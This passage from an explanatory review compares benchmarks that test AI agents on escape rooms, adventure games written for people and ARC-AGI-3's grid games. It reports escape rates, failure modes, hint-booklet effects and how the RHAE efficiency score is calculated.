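Wang and colleagues report that agents escape much less often as the chain gets longer. For GPT-4o, nearly all of the decline came between levels 1 and 2, when the agent first had to find something and bring it to the door. Adding another prop made almost no difference to its results. Only Doubao 1.5 Pro lost a large share of its escapes at both stages.

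Wang and colleagues also ran two newer models on level 2. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, had the same escape rate as GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a grab success rate of 39.0%, compared with 20.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it escaped only one more of the eleven rooms (54.5% compared with 45.5%).

### Failing with the key in hand

Comparing prop gain with escape rate gives an idea of where each model failed. Each level 2 room has one prop, a key or password, so the percentages convert directly into numbers of rooms. GPT-4o obtained the prop in nine of the eleven rooms and escaped from eight, so most of its failures came before it had the prop. Gemini 1.5 Pro obtained the prop in ten rooms, more than any other model, but escaped from only six, so it usually failed at a later step when it didn't escape.

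GPT-4o had the same trouble at level 3. In the rooms where the note came first, it obtained every prop every time but escaped only 72.7% of the time. After that, it still had to find the door again, walk over to it, put the red dot on it and select the key. In a text-only room, an agent only has to choose the key and perhaps give a command to go to the door.

Gemini escaped from 63.6% of the rooms where the note came first and 30.0% of those where the key came first. GPT-4o escaped at nearly the same rate in both types, 72.7% and 70.0%, and people escaped from every room. Wang and colleagues suggest that Gemini was better at looking for notes than at recognising and handling keys. But there were only ten or eleven rooms of each type, so a few awkward layouts could account for much of Gemini's gap.

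### Different models got stuck in different ways

The logs show habits that the scores don't:

- *GPT-4o* first walked around to get an overall view of the room and mostly looked straight ahead. In longer games it tended to repeat earlier actions and go over the same paths.
- *Gemini 1.5 Pro* usually stayed at its starting point and looked around before moving. It often looked down at tables and chairs, which may explain why it found so many props. It also got stuck in corners.
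- *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* got trapped in places too.
- *Llama 3.2 11B* grabbed at many things, apparently hoping to hit a prop. It could take in only one image at a time, which Wang and colleagues blame for its poor aim.
- *Phi-3 Vision* kept turning on the spot, didn't react to doors and never produced a valid interaction with an object.

Several models also failed to put the red dot on their target. People changed their approach quickly when a door or object wouldn't open, while models often tried the same thing again. The paper gives no counts for these errors, as with EscapeBench's error types, so it isn't clear how many of GPT-4o's failures came from repeated paths and how many from bad aim. Some successes were accidental, as when a model aimed at a television and picked up a key.

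The distance GPT-4o and Gemini walked barely correlated with the length of the shortest route through the props to the exit (-0.06 and 0.06). If the agents had known where they were going, they should have walked farther in rooms with longer routes. They seem to have spent most of their movement searching or recovering from wrong turns.

### A password on the wall

Wang and colleagues also tested a variant that displayed the password as a pattern of numbers on the wall instead of in a note. When the pattern was near the door, GPT-4o read it at once and left within five steps. Gemini had the pattern in view but did not treat it as a password, and kept searching the rest of the room.

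They then moved the pattern away from the door. GPT-4o went back and forth between the bed and the wall without recognising the password until time ran out. It had easily read the same kind of pattern before, so poor perception is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When the numbers were beside the door, their position suggested what they were for. With the pattern elsewhere, the agent had to make the connection itself and remember it while moving. This is a single case, but it shows that moving a clue can make a task require reasoning as well as reading.

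### Two rooms and a story

In another test, the agent had to get through two rooms in a row. The second room had two doors, so the agent also had to tell the exit from the entrance. Wang and colleagues first gave the agent a record of a successful escape from the first room and tested it on the second. GPT-4o escaped in 70% to 90% of these games, depending on the levels of the two rooms.

When GPT-4o had to complete both rooms itself, and the second was a level 2 room, it succeeded in 50% of games on average. Much of this drop comes from having to succeed twice. Based on its single-room results, GPT-4o would be expected to succeed in about 73% of games with a level 1 room followed by a level 2 room and 53% of games with two level 2 rooms, an average of 63%. The remaining 13-point gap could be due to the extra door, the longer history or chance.

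After an escape, the agent can also try an optional task: reconstructing the story behind the room. GPT-4o and Gemini scored 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 5. In the paper's example, the second note told of a secret society in an old mansion. Both models described their escape accurately, but wrote only that the note probably contained some story. They had apparently picked it up without reading it. Ignoring the note made sense for escaping, since it doesn't help anyone get out, but it left the models unable to reconstruct the story.

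### EscapeCraft-4D: sound and clues that vanish

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) added sound and time to the simulator in *Evaluating Time Awareness and Cross-modal Active Perception of Large Models*. They call the result EscapeCraft-4D, with time as the fourth dimension.

The rooms contain two kinds of sound. *Ambient* sound, such as wind outside the exit door, plays continuously and gets louder as the agent approaches its source. It contains no code, but an agent can use it to find its way. *Triggered* sound comes from an object such as a recorder and plays only if the agent is close enough, faces the object and chooses the trigger action. The recording may contain a password, an instruction or a plausible but irrelevant number.

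The basic levels follow MM-Escape's pattern. At level 1 the agent only has to find and open the door. At level 2 it has to trigger a recording to get the door's password. At level 3 it needs both a recording and a physical item. Misleading versions of levels 2 and 3 add a second object that plays irrelevant numbers.

Level 2 also has a timed version. The recording tells the agent where to find a password, which disappears for good after a limited time. An agent that is too slow can't come back for it later, although it could in all the rooms described so far.

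### How actions use up time

Dong and colleagues give each action a cost in simulated seconds. The agent walks at 2 metres per second and turns at 60 degrees per second, and each grab or trigger takes half a second. Suppose the recording says that the password is on the wall behind the agent, 6 metres away:

1. Turning 180 degrees takes 3 seconds.
2. Walking 6 metres takes another 3 seconds.
3. The agent sees the password after 6 seconds. The password stays visible for 20 seconds, so the agent has 14 seconds to spare.

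An agent that first turned in a full circle to look around would use 6 more seconds. The listed times cover only actions, so the model's thinking time is unlimited. The timed level therefore tests whether an agent avoids wasted moves and does urgent things first, not how quickly the model thinks.

The score for this level is

Time score = 1 − (time taken to find the clue / time limit)

or zero if the agent doesn't find the clue in time. The agent in the example would get 1 − 6/20, or 0.70. Like SPL, this score combines success with speed, so an average doesn't show whether an agent was slow or missed some of the clues.

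### Results with sound

GPT-4o could not take text, images and sound together through OpenAI's interface, so Dong and colleagues built an agent from two versions of it, one for text and images and one for sound. The other models take all three directly. The table gives escape rates, except in the last column.

| Agent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Misleading level 2 | Misleading level 3 | Time score |
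|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o agent | 90.9% | 81.8% | 45.5% | 72.7% | 63.6% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 100% | 72.7% | 27.3% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 63.6% | 27.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 18.2% | 27.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MGM-Omni-32B | 27.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview is about a year and a half newer than GPT-4o, but it led only at level 1. There are no results for people, so we can't say how hard the level 3 rooms would be for someone who can hear and see normally.

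Level 3 runs failed earlier in the game than those in MM-Escape, where GPT-4o often had the key but couldn't get out. At level 3, prop gain equalled the escape rate for both GPT-4o (45.5%) and Gemini (27.3%). Since an agent can't escape without the physical item, the failed runs must never have obtained it. Dong and colleagues found that failed runs at levels 2 and 3 often ended up near the centre of the room or in a far corner, and that many missed the area where they could trigger the recorder. Successful level 3 runs typically went to the recorder first and then to the exit.

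Both GPT-4o and Gemini escaped from misleading level 3 more often than from basic level 3, and Gemini's rate more than doubled. This is surprising because a misleading sound should not make a room easier. The two levels use different sets of eleven rooms, so differences in layout and chance probably outweighed the effect of the sound.

Dong and colleagues also count an agent as misled if it tries to use the irrelevant number within three steps of hearing it. The GPT-4o agent played the misleading recording in 14 of the 22 rooms and was misled every time, while Gemini played it in nine and was misled in two. But the GPT-4o agent still escaped from about two thirds of the misleading rooms. A wrong password seems to do little more than use up a step, so an agent that tries the number may simply be testing it. Qwen3-Omni-Instruct was never misled, but it never escaped from these rooms either,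 and a low rate of being misled is only impressive if the agent can also use the correct clue.

In the timed rooms, Qwen3-Omni-Thinking scored better than Gemini, although it escaped from far fewer of the ordinary level 2 rooms. The score only covers the run until the agent finds the clue, not entering the password or leaving. Across all runs, higher time scores correlated moderately (0.43) with escaping more often.

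### Sound can also help

Dong and colleagues tested the effect of ambient sound by running the level 1 rooms with and without the sound at the exit. With sound, agents had more to process but took shorter, more direct paths. They were also closer to the exit during the middle of the run, and more of them got within 1.5 metres of it; both of these differences were statistically significant. Because the layouts were identical, this comparison is much stronger evidence about sound than comparing the basic and misleading levels.

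Dong and colleagues argue that models which take in sound directly coordinate their senses better than the GPT-4o agent, which first converts sound into text. They cite these models' higher success rate when trying to trigger a sound. Gemini had a higher rate than the GPT-4o agent at both levels with triggered sound, but each Qwen model did so at only one. The GPT-4o agent still had the highest average escape rate over the basic levels, at 72.7%. Converting sound into text may lose information about loudness and direction, but this agent was able to use spoken passwords.

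### VirtualEnv's four levels

Swain, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VirtualEnv*, present a simulation platform built on a commercial game engine, Unreal Engine 5. It includes a design for escape rooms at four levels:

1. A single clue leads directly to the key.
2. The agent has to complete a task, such as arranging coloured objects, before it gets the real clue.
3. Two separate puzzles each give a clue, and the agent needs both to find the key.
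4. The agent gets two clues, one true and one misleading, and has to work out which to trust.

In the third level, the agent must combine the results of two independent puzzles, which MM-Escape's single chain doesn't require. The fourth is close to EscapeCraft-4D's misleading rooms. VirtualEnv adds only designs to the comparison, because Swain and colleagues report no scores for any of the escape rooms.

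The VirtualEnv experiments cover household tasks instead. Agents give commands such as "walk to" a container, and the platform handles the steering, but they still had trouble searching. Claude 3 Opus, the best model tested, succeeded in 88% of attempts to watch television but only 70% of attempts to find an object. The most common failure, at 30.4%, was repeatedly circling the same rooms without finding the target. This resembles GPT-4o's repeated paths in MM-Escape and suggests that exploring is still difficult when agents don't have to control their own movement.

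### Choosing a view or moving freely

VisEscape uses still views, so the agent needs no motor control. An agent that chooses to inspect an object gets a usable picture of it and can't end up facing a corner. The list of actions also spares the agent much of the visual search, because it shows what the agent can act on in the current view. The agent still has to decide where to look and interpret what it sees. Lim and colleagues acknowledge the fixed set of actions as a limitation.

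Free movement in MM-Escape and EscapeCraft-4D adds motor control and visual search. A level 3 room in MM-Escape contains about 15 objects, and only the box and the first note are useful at the start. The agent has to pick these out without a list of which objects matter, possibly from a poor angle, then judge the distance and centre them in its view. This is closer to what a robot would have to do, but it means a model can understand the puzzle perfectly and still fail.

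Scores were higher in MM-Escape, where agents move freely, although free movement might be expected to lower them. GPT-4o escaped from 71% of the hardest single rooms in MM-Escape, while no model reached 10% in VisEscape without help. VisEscape's puzzles are probably much harder, since people always escaped in MM-Escape but failed in 17.5% of attempts in VisEscape. *SpatialWorld* (2026), a benchmark for spatial reasoning, says that differences in tasks and interfaces make agents' abilities hard to compare across 3D simulators in general. To measure how much free movement itself lowers scores, researchers would have to test agents in the same rooms with free movement and with a list of views.

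## Can agents finish adventure games written for people?

TextQuests, TALES and FlashAdventure include games written for people, unlike AgentEscapeBench, VisEscape and MM-Escape, whose rooms exist only to test AI models. The agents play the original games, not simplified copies. The models tested, from 2025 or earlier, rarely finished one of these games. None completed any of the 25 text adventures in TextQuests without a hint booklet, and the best agents completed two of the 34 browser games in FlashAdventure.

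### How TextQuests runs a game

Infocom's text adventures can take a person more than 30 hours and hundreds of exact commands to finish. Phan and colleagues tell the model the game's name and maximum score, and ask it to finish the game. At each turn the model receives all the game's text so far, along with its own earlier commands and the short explanation it wrote for each. It then writes a new explanation and gives one command. The harness discards any longer private reasoning, so an idea carries over to the next turn only if the model wrote it in the explanation.

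The agent has no notepad, map or route-finding tool. To find where it left an object, it has to search a history that can exceed 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

The environment saves the game after every command, and the agent can return to any earlier point with a "restore" command. After 500 steps, this feature raised progress by more than 10 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and by 6 for Grok 3 Mini. The agent also gets the text of the "feelies", printed items that came in the game's box and often contained information needed for a puzzle.

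### With and without the hint booklets

Infocom sold official hint booklets called InvisiClues, which answer questions about each puzzle with a series of increasingly explicit hints. For the dam in *Zork I*, the first hint is that the player can turn a bolt, the next is that this takes a wrench, and the one after that is that the player must activate the control panel. The buttons that activate the panel are mentioned in a separate entry.

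Phan and colleagues ran each model once without the booklets and once with the whole booklet in its context from the start. Unlike a walkthrough, the booklet leaves the agent to work out which entry applies to its situation. EscapeBench's hints name the place and the action. The table shows some of the 22 models.

| Model | Progress without clues | Progress with clues | Games finished with clues (of 25) |
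|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 37.5% | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.9% | 42.1% | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.3% | 13.4% | 0 |

(Another table in the paper gives GPT-5 71.2% with clues.)

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 scored almost the same without the booklets but 23 points apart with them. Claude Haiku 3.5 gained hardly anything from the booklets. Using written advice in a long game therefore seems to be a separate ability from solving the puzzles unaided, and the weaker models had little of it.

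With the booklets, GPT-5 made about half of the progress it had missed without them. It still fell 30 points short of finishing everything, and allowing 800 steps instead of 500 raised its progress only to 74.7%. So a good part of the difficulty is not in thinking of the solution.

Judging from the logs, agents seem to have trouble keeping track of what happened earlier in the game. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then couldn't get down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had used to climb it, which were in their history. In *Zork I*, models thought they had dropped a matchbook in the Studio when it was in the Atlantis Room. Phan and colleagues also saw agents that believed they were carrying things they had never picked up. As the history got longer, agents became more likely to repeat old actions than to make new plans.

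GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures describe the middle of 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced a public ranking that includes text adventures. Gemini 3 Pro led its text part in late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 was second on average. But the ranking averages the adventures with tests of coding, systems administration and reasoning, so a high place doesn't show how many games a model can finish.

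*Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* (derekjames, June 2026) reported that recent models were still failing a home-made ten-room adventure. Claude Opus 5 finished it in August, but the game is far shorter than anything by Infocom, so this is weak evidence of how Opus 5 would do in TextQuests.

### Progress is not the same as points

Infocom's games keep their own score, and earlier research mostly used it. *Playing With AI* (2026), a study of chatbots in *Zork I*, still records the game's score out of 350 as a rough indicator of progress. Phan and colleagues count checkpoints instead. An agent's progress in game *g*, written *P*<sub>g</sub>, is the highest percentage of that game's checkpoints it had completed at any moment, and the benchmark score is the average over the *N* = 25 games:

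Average progress = (1/*N*) Σ *P*<sub>g</sub>

Taking the highest value means that an agent doesn't lose credit when it restores an earlier save.

The points reward exploration, and they can also understate progress. A player can finish the story in *Moonmist* or *The Witness* without earning the maximum score. *The Witness* has as many as 30 endings, so its points partly reward playing it again.

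Progress also has a weakness, because it counts every checkpoint in a game equally. An agent that scores 38% has reached 38% of the checkpoints, but if the later puzzles are harder, it has done less than 38% of the work.

TextQuests also has a harm score, which adds up the actions that annotators labelled as harmful. The Center for AI Safety includes it in a ranking of models by risk. GPT-5 scored 17.2 without clues and Grok 4 scored 30.4 (lower is better). Because the score is a total, it rises with the length of play, and GPT-5's rose to 26.2 over 800 steps. Phan and colleagues advise dividing by the number of steps when runs differ in length.

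### The gap between generated and human-written games

For the TALES benchmark, Cui and colleagues combined four groups of *synthetic* games, which researchers built or generated for testing, with the 54 human-written games in Jericho. They gave 34 models a minimal prompt that asked for the highest score and suggested the "help" command if they got stuck. The table gives the best average score out of 100 in each group of games, for models without and with built-in reasoning.

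| Group | Games | What the player does | Best without reasoning | Best with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 10 | Finds ingredients and follows a recipe | 95.5 | 100.0 |
| TextWorldExpress | 16 | Plays faster versions of similar games | 81.6 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld | 12 | Does household tasks | 75.0 | 83.3 |
| ScienceWorld | 30 | Does school science tasks | 82.3 | 80.1 |
| Jericho | 54 | Plays adventures written by people | 9.5 | 13.4 |

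Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model without built-in reasoning in every group. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.4 in Jericho, based on a single run, while most models had five runs.

The 100-step cap explains only part of the gap, since 13.4% is less than a quarter of the 57% that Jericho's walkthroughs reach in their first 100 steps.

Cui and colleagues conclude that models struggle to reason over a very long history in which the important facts are few and far apart. They also think a failure in one kind of reasoning leads to failures in the others. For example, an agent that doesn't notice it failed to pick up an item will later make plans that depend on having it.

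Their analysis of the *Zork I* runs fits this. No agent got more than half the available points. Some tried to use objects they had seen in a different room, or kept circling the same few places. Some spent a long time on a door although they had already found another way in. Others didn't understand that they needed a light to survive in the dark, the game's best-known rule. This happened even though the models had very likely seen *Zork* playthroughs in training.

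Length could explain the gap, since Jericho's walkthroughs average 87 steps and ScienceWorld's 42, but it doesn't predict the scores well among the synthetic groups. ALFWorld has the shortest solutions, at about six steps, and the lowest score for models without reasoning. Its difficulty comes mainly from poor feedback. An agent can hold only one object at a time, but if it tries to pick up a second, the game reports only that nothing happens, and even the best agents often failed to work out why.

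Another test in TALES also counts against length as the whole explanation. In "Simon Says With Memory", the agent gets a list of actions at the start and has to carry them out in order. Cui and colleagues studied the logs only of models that scored at least 90% on the 100-step version. These models could follow a hundred instructions, yet they still got stuck in *Zork I*, where they had to find out for themselves what to do. This resembles the contrast between GPT-5's long runs in the running-total task and its failures in AgentEscapeBench. (Scores on Simon Says also correlate at 0.83 with progress in TALES as a whole, but stronger models tend to do better at almost everything.)

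Generated games are also more alike than games written for people. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, notes that TextWorld controls the vocabulary, quests and layout of its games, while the puzzles and language in Jericho's games don't come from a common grammar. One Jericho game follows an office worker's ordinary morning, and another is a horror story in the style of H. P. Lovecraft. An agent that has understood one generated cooking game knows roughly what the next will require, but it has to start again with each Jericho game.

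TALES shows a very large gap, but not how much of it is due to length, unclear goals or variety. Jericho's shortest games take about 17 steps and its longest over 500, so comparing agents across these games would be one way to begin separating the causes.

### FlashAdventure: screenshots and a mouse

The agents in *FlashAdventure* (2025) see only the screen and act with mouse clicks and key presses, as a person would. The 34 games were free browser games of five types: detective stories, hidden-object games, room escapes, visual novels and simulations. The researchers chose games without strict time limits that people can finish in an hour or two. Agents have to see and aim, as in MM-Escape but not TextQuests, and the games were not designed for AI models.

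For 27 of the games, the researchers defined 4 to 12 *milestones* (checkpoints) per game. Three researchers read each walkthrough independently and dropped any milestone they didn't agree on. For the other seven games, which are simulations, the researchers used the on-screen score as a share of the maximum.

These games show their state only on the screen, and sometimes only after the player opens the right menu, so a program can't read it directly as it can in a text adventure. The researchers therefore built an automatic judge from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After the agent stops, the judge receives a list of milestones and takes over the game where the agent left it. It might click on a notebook to see how many suspects the agent has found. In most games it checks the milestones in order and stops at the first one the agent has not reached, so an agent that reached the first two of six milestones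 but not the third would score 2/6.

The judge agreed with people on 94% of 300 sampled runs. It was less reliable when it had to count several items at once.

The best agents finished only two games (5.9%), both hidden-object games from the *Grim Tales* series. People finished 51.0% within the same cap of 1,000 steps, which is the fair comparison, and 97.1% with no limit. The agents used models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

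The researchers report that agents commonly went back to the same places and repeated actions, misread unusual screen layouts, and stuck rigidly to the final goal. In a room escape, for instance, an agent might stay by the door and miss the clues nearby.

### Using a clue 250 steps later

In a detective game, a player may question a suspect early on and learn only much later what the answers meant. *FlashAdventure* calls the delay between seeing information and being able to act on it the *observation-behaviour gap*. The gap averaged 251 steps in recordings of people playing. In two examples, 99 and 421 steps passed between a player picking up an item and benefiting from it.

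These figures come from people who didn't know the solution, so the gaps include some wandering and would be shorter for a player following a walkthrough. Even so, the basic agents in EscapeBench and VisEscape have such short memories that they would have lost a clue like this long before they needed it.

The researchers tried to close the gap with a harness called COAST, which works in a cycle:

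1. It explores for a while and writes down possible clues without trying to solve anything.
2. It looks for pairs of clues and earlier observations that might belong together, and turns each pair into a task. One such task was to use a boy's newspaper to replace the old one in a bird cage.
3. It tries the tasks, crosses off those that succeed and starts again.

Connecting the clues is harder than storing them. A typical game produced about 150 clues, which are easy to store because they take up some 13,000 tokens, a small part of what the model can read at once. In one *Grim Tales* game, the full harness finished in 225 steps, while a version without the second stage took 790. Over five test games, leaving out this stage lowered average milestone completion from 65.6% to 57.9%.

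Across all 34 games, however, COAST helped much less. It finished two games, while the same model with its ordinary computer-use software finished none, and it raised milestone completion by at most 2.8 percentage points. If forgotten clues were the main obstacle, a list of every clue should have helped more. COAST still used the same model to look at the screen, so it didn't fix mistakes in reading the screen. It also had no consistent advantage in visual novels, where less time passes between finding a clue and using it.

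The researchers then gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the correct subtasks in two games. In a Sherlock Holmes mystery, it reached every milestone in 758 steps, compared with one milestone in 1,000 steps without help, so its main difficulty there was knowing what to do next. In *Computer Office Escape*, which depends on recognising complex patterns, it couldn't carry out the puzzles even when it knew what to do, and it failed to reach the first milestone.

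### What authored games add

Authored games can mislead the player in ways that research rooms seldom do. In *Wishbringer*, only the gravedigger has the key to a locked gate, so the player can never unlock it and has to leave by another, open gate. In MM-Escape, every locked object on the way out can be opened with something in the room, so looking for the key is always right. An agent that relied on this rule in *Wishbringer* would search for a key it could never get. EscapeCraft-4D does include misleading recordings, but they are all of one type.

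A mistake can also make the game impossible to finish. TALES calls such a position a *dead state*. Most of its synthetic groups have them too, but in a long story the player may not discover the mistake until much later. If the player doesn't feed a sandwich to a dog near the start of Infocom's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the dog eats them near the end. The restore command in TextQuests lets an agent undo such a mistake, but the agent first has to realise something is wrong and guess how far back to go.

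### What they cost

Much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the genre's conventions. Experienced players pick up everything they can carry, look at every object and save often. They also know which commands a 1980s text adventure is likely to accept. An agent or person unfamiliar with these conventions may do badly even if they reason well.

It's hard to say how much this matters in TextQuests, because Phan and colleagues compare agents with an ideal walkthrough rather than with people playing under the same conditions. Infocom's customers got stuck often enough to buy hint booklets. Without one, most of them would probably also have failed to finish a game in 500 commands, so the agents' failure to finish any game is weaker evidence against them than it first appears.

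The games' original scoring also makes results hard to compare. TALES uses it throughout, while TextQuests replaces it with checkpoints. The 13.4 for Jericho in TALES therefore measures points and can't be compared with the 37.8% in TextQuests, which measures checkpoints over a longer run, even though both benchmarks include *Zork I*. FlashAdventure mixes both methods. A version of COAST that only looked for clues got 83% of the maximum score in the simulation *Sort the Court* without finishing the game, and reached 22% of the milestones in a room escape. Both figures count equally towards an average, but getting 83% in a game that awards points steadily may take less skill than getting 22% in one where every milestone is a puzzle.

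## Can agents work out a game whose rules and goal are not stated?

An agent in an escape room has a clear goal, which is to get out, and an agent playing *Zork* has the game's name and was probably trained on text about it. ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of small games on a coloured grid, provides neither kind of help. When it came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. By December the best score under the organiser's standard harness was above 80%.

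### A grid, a few keys and no instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions in AI reasoning, made 135 games for the benchmark. Anyone can play 25 of them. The foundation tests companies' models on another 55, the *semi-private* set, and keeps the last 55 for its competition. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, the private games are much harder than the public ones for both people and AI, and share few mechanics with them.

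At each turn the agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours. Sometimes it receives several grids in a row, which show an animation such as an object sliding across the screen. It then chooses one action. The available actions vary by game and include some or all of five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nothing on the grid changes until the agent acts, so quick reactions don't help.

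The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply. It doesn't explain what the keys do or what counts as a win.

In cd82, a public game that appears in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. To recreate a target in the top left of the grid, the player has to turn the container the right way before dipping it. The task is simple once explained, but the player starts with only coloured cells and unlabelled keys.

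Each game has at least six levels, and the public games have six to ten. The first level is a deliberately easy tutorial, because the designers can't explain the game in text and the player has to learn from an early success. Later levels add new mechanics and combine them with earlier ones. The designers reject games that have a single mechanic and only get bigger or harder.

### No numbers, letters or keys

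The designers also exclude anything that requires knowledge of a particular culture. The games contain no letters or numbers, no recognisable pictures such as flowers or keys, and no conventions such as green for "go". They rely only on what psychologists call *core knowledge*: objects persist and collide, one shape can be inside another, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. The games' names are four-character codes, since a descriptive name might give away the goal.

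A language model can use its prior knowledge in an escape room, where a key probably opens a door, but in ARC-AGI-3 a small yellow shape could be the key, the door or the player.

A model could also benefit from having seen a similar game, so the designers tested whether their games were different enough from one another. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games probably had too much in common.

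*ARC-AGI-3* names four abilities that the games call on, and cd82 shows how they fit together:

- *Exploration* includes pressing each key to see what it does.
- *Modelling* is turning what the agent has seen into rules that predict what will happen next. Here the agent has to conclude that one key turns the container and the other dips it.
- *Goal-setting* is working out what to aim for. Nobody tells the agent that the shape in the corner is a target.
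- *Planning and execution* is finding a series of turns and dips that produces the target, and changing it if something unexpected happens.

Goal-setting is the main ability tested here that escape rooms don't test. The score doesn't separate the four abilities, so an agent that efficiently pursues the wrong goal can get the same zero as one that knows the goal but can't reach it.

### A million random moves

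If an agent could win by pressing keys at random, a win would be weak evidence that it had understood the game. ARC Prize therefore has a program play every game at random before accepting it. It uses a run of up to 50,000 steps to find levels that a player can win by accident, then a run of a million steps to check that random play never wins any level after the tutorial. Another million-step run is mainly for finding crashes and faulty frames.

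The designers also map the states of a level as a graph, with an arrow for each action that leads from one state to another. They use the graph to calculate or estimate a random player's chance of winning, which should be no more than 1 in 10,000. The chance is 1 in 355 in the first level of the public game ls20, but the designers accept some lucky wins in tutorial levels.

A million random steps give reasonably strong protection against levels that can be won by chance. If one attempt at a level takes 50 steps, that amounts to 20,000 attempts. If none of them wins, we can be 95% confident that the chance of a random win is below about 1 in 6,700 per attempt.

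An agent can search more effectively than a random player without understanding much. In a 2025 preview competition with three hidden games, a team called Tufa Labs won with a score of 12.58%, using a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture. The runner-up built a map of the states it had visited and scored 6.71%. ARC Prize describes both as exploring as many actions as possible in the hope of finding a win. Random-play checks don't stop this kind of agent, so the scoring has to penalise the extra actions it uses.

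### What "100% solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public (458 according to a separate ARC Prize post) at a centre in San Francisco. Ten or more people usually tried each game. Each person had one attempt of up to 30 minutes at a game, but could restart a level. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people finished every level.

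The ARC-AGI-3 games are "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least one person solved each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games. In total, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. The private games are harder, so their completion rate is probably lower.

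### How the score works

The score, *Relative Human Action Efficiency* (RHAE), compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number taken by people new to the game. SPL, which inspired RHAE, compares the agent with a player who already knows the answer.

For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the median. If there are two middle people, it takes the slower one. This is the human baseline *h*. If the agent completes the level in *a* actions, the level score is

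*S* = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An unfinished level scores zero. (The formula in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 1.32, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation both give 1.15 as the maximum.)

Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on. For a game with *n* levels, the game score is

*E* = Σ *l* · *S*<sub>l</sub> / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

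where *l* is the number of the level. There is also a cap on the whole game. An agent that completes only the first *k* levels can't score more than (1 + … + *k*) / (1 + … + *n*), however fast it was. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

If people need 20 actions for a level and the agent needs 40, the agent scores (20/40)², or 25%, on that level. The table includes this level in an invented six-level game.

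| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 115% (144% before the cap) | 3 | 3.45 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 4 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 25% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 60 | Not finished | 0% | 6 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 9.51 and the weights to 21, so the agent gets 45% for the game. The agent was twice as slow as people on both level 1 and level 5, but level 5 counts five times as much. Completing five of six levels caps the score at 15/21, or 71%, which doesn't affect this agent because its score is lower. For an agent that earned 115% on each of the first five levels, the cap would reduce the score from 82% to 71%.

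Scoring each level separately stops long levels from dominating the overall score. In the public game vc33, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 takes fewer than five. If ARC Prize compared total actions, a small inefficiency on level 6 would outweigh anything the agent did on level 1.

On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline, which had been the second-best person's result on each level, and the maximum level score, which had been 100%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). In at least one level, an early blind choice could rule out the shortest route, so a very fast baseline partly rewarded luck. Under the old maximum, someone who was much faster than the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%.

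### What the squaring rewards

Because of the squaring, an agent that takes twice as many actions as people gets a quarter of the credit instead of half, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. ARC Prize chose this to separate agents that are nearly as efficient as people from those that succeed by trying many things.

As a result, an agent that finishes a game can score lower than one that completes only the early levels efficiently. An agent that completes all six levels in twice the human number of actions scores 25%, while an agent that matches people on the first three levels but never completes the fourth scores 29%. Many readers would consider the agent that finished the game more capable.

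Exploring before acting can lower an agent's score a little or a lot, depending on when the agent does it. In the next table, each of six levels has a human baseline of 20 actions, and three agents each complete the game in 180 actions.

| How the agent uses its 60 extra actions | Score |
|---|---|
| All on level 1 | 96% |
| All on level 6 | 73% |
| Ten on each level | 44% |

An agent loses very little of its score if it investigates the controls thoroughly on the tutorial level and then plays directly, but it loses more than half if it double-checks its ideas on every level. Later levels introduce new mechanics, so agents have to do some exploring there too, but the human baseline includes the exploration people needed.

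Too much exploration on one level can also end the run. To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level. If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent still exploring after 100 scores nothing for that level or any after it.

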